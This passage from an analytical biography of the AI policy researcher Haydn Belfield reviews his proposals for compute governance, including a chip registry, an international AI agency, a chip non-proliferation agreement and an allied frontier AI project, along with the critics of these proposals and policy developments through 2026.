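An international chip registry would increase visibility by tracking who owns each advanced AI chip. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique identifier that is difficult to remove or forge. Every company that made, sold or resold the chip would report the transfer to the registry, which would record the new owner. Inspectors could compare these records with the chips in a data centre. If 1,000 were missing, they could identify the company that last reported having them and hold it responsible. Secretly making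 unregistered chips would be very hard because so few factories can make advanced chips.

The registry would record where chips were, but not what computations they ran. To learn that, regulators would need reports from cloud companies, or technology that could confirm some facts about a computation without revealing the rest. There is also no settled way to add the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip.

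Enforcement could go further: a chip might carry a digital licence that the regulator has to renew, and slow down or stop if the licence expires. The authors call such ideas highly speculative. A hacker, a hostile government or an AI system out of human control could also use a remote off switch, so they would consider one only where the expected harm was extremely high.

### Risks, guardrails and critics

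The authors concede a long list of risks and offer five guardrails, which deal with some of the risks much better than others.

| Risk | Guardrail |
|---|---|
| Monitoring could expose people's private use of computers | Exclude consumer hardware and non-AI chips; data-centre AI chips were only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022 |
| Regulators could leak commercial secrets | Collect as little as possible, and develop technology that reveals only whether a company has complied |
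| Governments or large companies could abuse centralised control | Set legal limits, with judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports |
| Controls could slow economic growth | Intervene in advance only against harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards |
| Better chips and algorithms could make thresholds obsolete | Review them at least once a year |
| Small, specialised models could be dangerous | None within compute governance; other policies would have to cover them |
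| Companies and countries could smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain | None specific to this risk |

The first guardrail is probably stronger than the paper claims. The US executive order of 2023 required companies to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the paper puts the cost of renting that much compute at $100 million or more. But the calculation behind this figure is for 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. On the same assumptions about chip speed and price, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $520 million and take the cluster of 20,000 H100s more than six months, so no hobbyist would cross the threshold by accident.

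Small models are a more serious weakness of compute governance. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which anyone could download. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so capabilities that only a few companies can afford today will spread. Belfield and his co-authors reply that those companies will still reach each new capability first. Compute governance can then provide time to prepare defences, but it helps only if someone prepares them.

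Critics had attacked several of these ideas in 2023, before the paper came out. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, and Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected to proposals that companies should need a licence to use large amounts of compute. They argued that licences could keep out new competitors, concentrate power and let big companies capture the regulator. Thierer also doubted that rival blocs would ever agree on such controls. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford argued that cheap improvements after training can greatly change what a model can do, so the compute used in training may be a poor guide to its danger.

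The paper cites all three and accepts much of what they say. Bommasani's objection is a problem for any rule with a compute threshold, even a simple duty to report. Thierer's and Howard's objections count most against licences and off switches, and much less against a registry that only records who owns the chips. The case for visibility is therefore much stronger than the case for enforcement.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the federal reporting rule ended with it. But later that year California passed its own law on frontier AI, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a frontier model. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance across the US and abroad. SB 53 is mainly about transparency,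 so it belongs with the paper's milder proposals. The threshold cannot have originated in the paper, since the federal order came out more than three months earlier.

Chatham House noted that the world's compute is concentrated in the United States. This makes compute easier to govern, but mainly for the US government. Other countries would need American cooperation for almost any of the international schemes that Belfield and his co-authors describe.

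## The proposal for four AI institutions and the move to Google DeepMind

Seven months after the 2024 compute paper appeared, Belfield combined several of its policies into his own proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions for controlling how companies train frontier models, from national laws to a joint project of the United States and its allies. He wrote the paper at LCFI with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and posted it on the research archive arXiv in July 2025.

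The proposal depends on Belfield's forecast that training compute could grow another 10,000-fold by 2030, about as much as it grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A data centre for such a training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. (At 700 watts each, even 10 million H100s would draw 7 gigawatts, so the estimate only works if later chips are more efficient.) If he is right, governments could regulate frontier AI by watching five to ten companies. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if extra compute stopped producing better models, or if developers found ways to use less of it or to spread training across many sites.

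### How chips hold the scheme together

Staying at the frontier of AI requires continually buying new chips, because old ones fall behind within a few years. Whoever controls the supply can therefore attach conditions to it, and all four proposed institutions rely on this leverage.

| Institution | Main model | How access to chips is the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Safety rules for nuclear plants and risky experiments | Companies that refuse oversight may not build up enough chips for a frontier training run |
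| International AI Agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Countries need its approval to import advanced chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Members sell advanced chips only to countries that the agency finds compliant |
| Allied public-private partnership | The programme that built the F-35 fighter | The project gets the newest chips first, so companies have a reason to join it |

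The domestic rules would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, because that amount is known in advance. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but often nobody knows that until after training, when someone may already have stolen the model.

Companies would first tell the government about each planned frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a safety case (a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe) and eventually wait for permission. They would also have to guard their models better. RAND, an American research institute, grades this kind of security from 1 to 5, and Belfield notes that no AI company had reached level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs but not governments. To catch secret training runs, auditors could send coded challenges to random chips in large data centres. A chip that fails to respond in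 time may be in use for an unreported run. Regulators could also delay a model's release until independent tests showed that it was safe enough.

The International AI Agency would make these national rules consistent and check that countries enforced them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and help to share its benefits. Belfield wanted it to grow out of the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, and the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its first checks would be simple, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised. Inspections of data centres would come much later. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree its model for inspections until the early 1970s.

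Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. He cites the hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to chip export controls, and the risk of espionage. China's absence would be a serious limitation, because the agency is supposed to reassure its members that nobody else is cutting corners, and China is the country they would worry about most.

The Secure Chips Agreement would build on the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. The 1968 NPT allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards, and the agreement would do the same for chips. It would stop a country from becoming a "compute haven" that attracts AI companies by having no rules.

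Enforcement would begin with a registry like the one in the 2024 paper. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. Inspectors might be able to check the location of later chips remotely. Their computer would send a chip a coded message and time the reply, which would take longer if a smuggler had moved the chip far away. Belfield estimates that a reply from China instead of Europe would take a few microseconds longer. Light travels only about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the true figure would be tens of milliseconds, and the method should work better than he suggests.

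### The allied project and concentrated power

In the fourth and most ambitious institution, the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies would jointly build the largest data centres and train frontier models there. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but Belfield thinks the comparison is poor because frontier AI has far more military importance than particle physics. He prefers to compare it to the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors. He gives the jet's initial research and development cost as $400 billion, though that is closer to the cost of developing and buying the American fleet. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

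The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance and train one model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation. In time, chipmakers might sell their best chips mainly, or even only, to the project. Private companies could still build smaller models or adapt the project's models, but could no longer compete at the frontier on their own.

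Belfield ranks this plan against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven properties. He puts the allied project first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. He argues, for example, that a rival power would be less afraid of a surprise attack, because an American president could not easily persuade allies and companies to join one in secret. He ranks the allied project second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility.

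These rankings are his own judgements, and the details of the plan weaken some of them. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. The US government would probably make the decisions and consult the allies or merely inform them, which is not very different from a national project with extra funders. The allies' main protection is that they could leave and withdraw their resources, including the Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories that the chips depend on. Belfield takes this threat seriously but doubts that the East Asian allies could carry it out, since they rely on the United States for defence against China.

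He also worries that the plan would concentrate power by reducing the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". It could stifle different approaches to AI, and someone in control of it could misuse it against democracy at home, so he wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts. His main answer to these concerns is that rising costs are already concentrating power. He had already made this point on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that if training costs kept rising, "Big Tech will be the only game in town".

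That answer is only partly convincing, because four companies can still expose one another's mistakes and their staff can leave for a rival. In his 2020 paper on activism, Belfield treated the freedom to quit as a major source of AI workers' power, but with only one frontier project, those workers would have no comparable employer to move to.

### Objections to the nuclear model

Belfield's best evidence for borrowing from nuclear policy is that many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3 companies, whereas each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. On this measure, chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment because fewer companies would have to cooperate. But the figures don't measure how hard it is to track chips after they are sold. A handful of companies can make millions of chips, and buyers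 can resell them.

Two Chatham House researchers, Afina and Lewis, had already rejected the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They pointed out that a nuclear weapon needs special materials, which inspectors can detect even from tiny traces. AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses, and anyone can copy an open model. They also saw no hard scientific evidence at the time that AI threatened human survival, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do.

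Belfield cites their article and replies that they are right about the finished model but not about its training, which needs huge amounts of equipment and electricity. He compares training to enriching uranium, a large industrial process that inspectors can monitor. He also says that testing models will show how dangerous they are, so governments need not agree on this beforehand.

The reply about training is a good one, but it does not help once a developer has published a model or a thief has copied it. The two sides are also closer than the title of the Chatham House article suggests. Afina and Lewis preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits, risk assessments and a gradual release of new products. Belfield's domestic rules include audits and risk assessments, but not gradual release. The two sides differ much more over international bodies, where the Chatham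 House researchers wanted a scientific panel like the one on climate change.

The weakest part of the scheme is its reliance on chips. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published later in AI Frontiers (2025), does not mention Belfield but argues that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. Even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, but AI becomes useful gradually, so a slightly weaker model that anyone can download may be enough for most military, commercial and criminal purposes.

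This last point has become more important since Belfield wrote. Chinese companies now publish models only months behind the best American ones. Control over chips might still decide who reaches a dangerous capability first, but others would soon follow.

Nuclear inspectors look for fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. PRCP, a peace research centre in Prague, objected in a 2024 policy brief that the equivalent amount of compute "will always be a moving target" because algorithms keep improving. Belfield expects governments to raise their compute thresholds over time so that the rules cover only a few systems. But better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower them.

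### What happened to the first steps

Belfield thought his plan was realistic because governments had already taken first steps. By December 2026 some of those steps had been taken further, but the United States had reversed several of the most important ones.

On domestic regulation, the American federal reporting rule no longer applies. California's SB 53 is in force, but the state enforces it with fines and cannot withhold chips. The EU has gone further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. Belfield wrote that the thresholds were all around 10<sup>26</sup>, but the EU's is 10<sup>25</sup>, ten times lower.

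The British and American safety institutes survived with a different emphasis, and in 2025 they became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still tests frontier models, which was the first stage in Belfield's plan for an international agency. The second stage was a network through which the institutes would share information and test models together. It first met in November 2024 and has since run several joint tests. At a later stage, Belfield planned for the agency to monitor whether companies and countries keep to common standards, but no international body does this yet.

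Belfield had also hoped that the summits would turn national rules into common standards. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, he and 29 co-authors wrote a memo on how to keep the summits going, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). It recommended annual summits with smaller meetings in between, a small permanent staff, and a core group of leading AI countries and companies to concentrate on the most advanced systems. A second track would discuss the benefits of AI with a wider range of countries. It also warned that the series could lose focus as it took on more subjects. The Paris summit did add subjects such as culture and the future of work, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration.

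In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. The panel assesses evidence but does not carry out inspections, so it is much closer to what the Chatham House researchers had asked for than to the agency Belfield proposed. In March 2026 a Chatham House report concluded that international AI governance had so far failed, because the politics and economics of AI make coordination "close to impossible". It advised governments and companies to prepare for a crisis that might make agreement possible. Belfield had expected each small step to create pressure for the next, but events so far fit the Chatham House view better.

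The chip controls have changed the most. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited exports of AI chips to most countries, but let companies buy more if they met security standards. This was probably the closest any government had come to the Secure Chips Agreement. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips, which were far more powerful than those the rules then allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Belfield had thought the controls had "such bipartisan US support that they will continue for the foreseeable future". Controls remain, but the US has less to offer in exchange for safety if it sells access for money.

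The allied project has not begun, and private companies still train the leading models. One of them now employs Belfield.

### The job at Google DeepMind

In June 2026 Belfield's X profile gave his job as "Research Scientist (Frontier Planning)" at Google DeepMind and still listed his Cambridge affiliations. No company staff page or announcement confirms the job, but people rarely misstate their employer on their own profile.

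It is unclear when Belfield joined Google DeepMind, but it was most likely between early 2025 and June 2026. The summit memo lists him at Cambridge and two of his co-authors, Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, at Google DeepMind. It would probably have listed him there too if he had already joined. The dates on which his papers appeared online do not narrow the range, because both were posted long after they were written. The four-institutions paper, which gives his affiliation as LCFI, was posted ten months after he finished it, and the summit memo reached arXiv around the turn of 2026, about a year after it was written.

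His other biographies don't make clear when he left CSER either. The University of Cambridge profile still listed his CSER post in July 2025, as did his first-person profile at the University of Oxford that November and his page at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy in June 2026. The Centre's page says that he has been at CSER "for the past five years", which would date the text to about 2022, but it also mentions his work on governing compute, so someone seems to have updated one sentence and left the rest. It is also possible that he kept a role at Cambridge.

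His work at the company has to be inferred. A 2024 Google DeepMind job advert describes "Frontier Governance and Planning" as one of three areas of work in its Frontier Safety and Governance Team. The staff forecast new capabilities and look for norms and institutions that could improve decisions about advanced AI. A later advert, still online in March 2026, describes a Frontier Strategy and Governance Team that does research and briefs senior leaders on the governance of artificial general intelligence. Neither advert mentions Belfield, but the work described in the first is close to his job title and earlier research. No publication yet lists him under the new affiliation.

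Before joining Google DeepMind, Belfield had proposed binding rules for companies like it. Under his plan, Google DeepMind might need a regulator's permission both to train and to release its largest models. Alphabet, its parent company, would report its chips to the registry. Eventually, Google DeepMind might have to join a government-led project to keep working at the frontier, though Belfield wanted participating companies to profit from it.

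At least one of these ideas has some support from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. According to AI Frontiers, he has called for an international institution to govern AI and offered the IAEA as an example. Belfield wrote his paper before he is known to have worked at the company, and Hassabis's comments do not make it company policy. Belfield has not publicly explained why he moved or said whether he still supports all four proposals.
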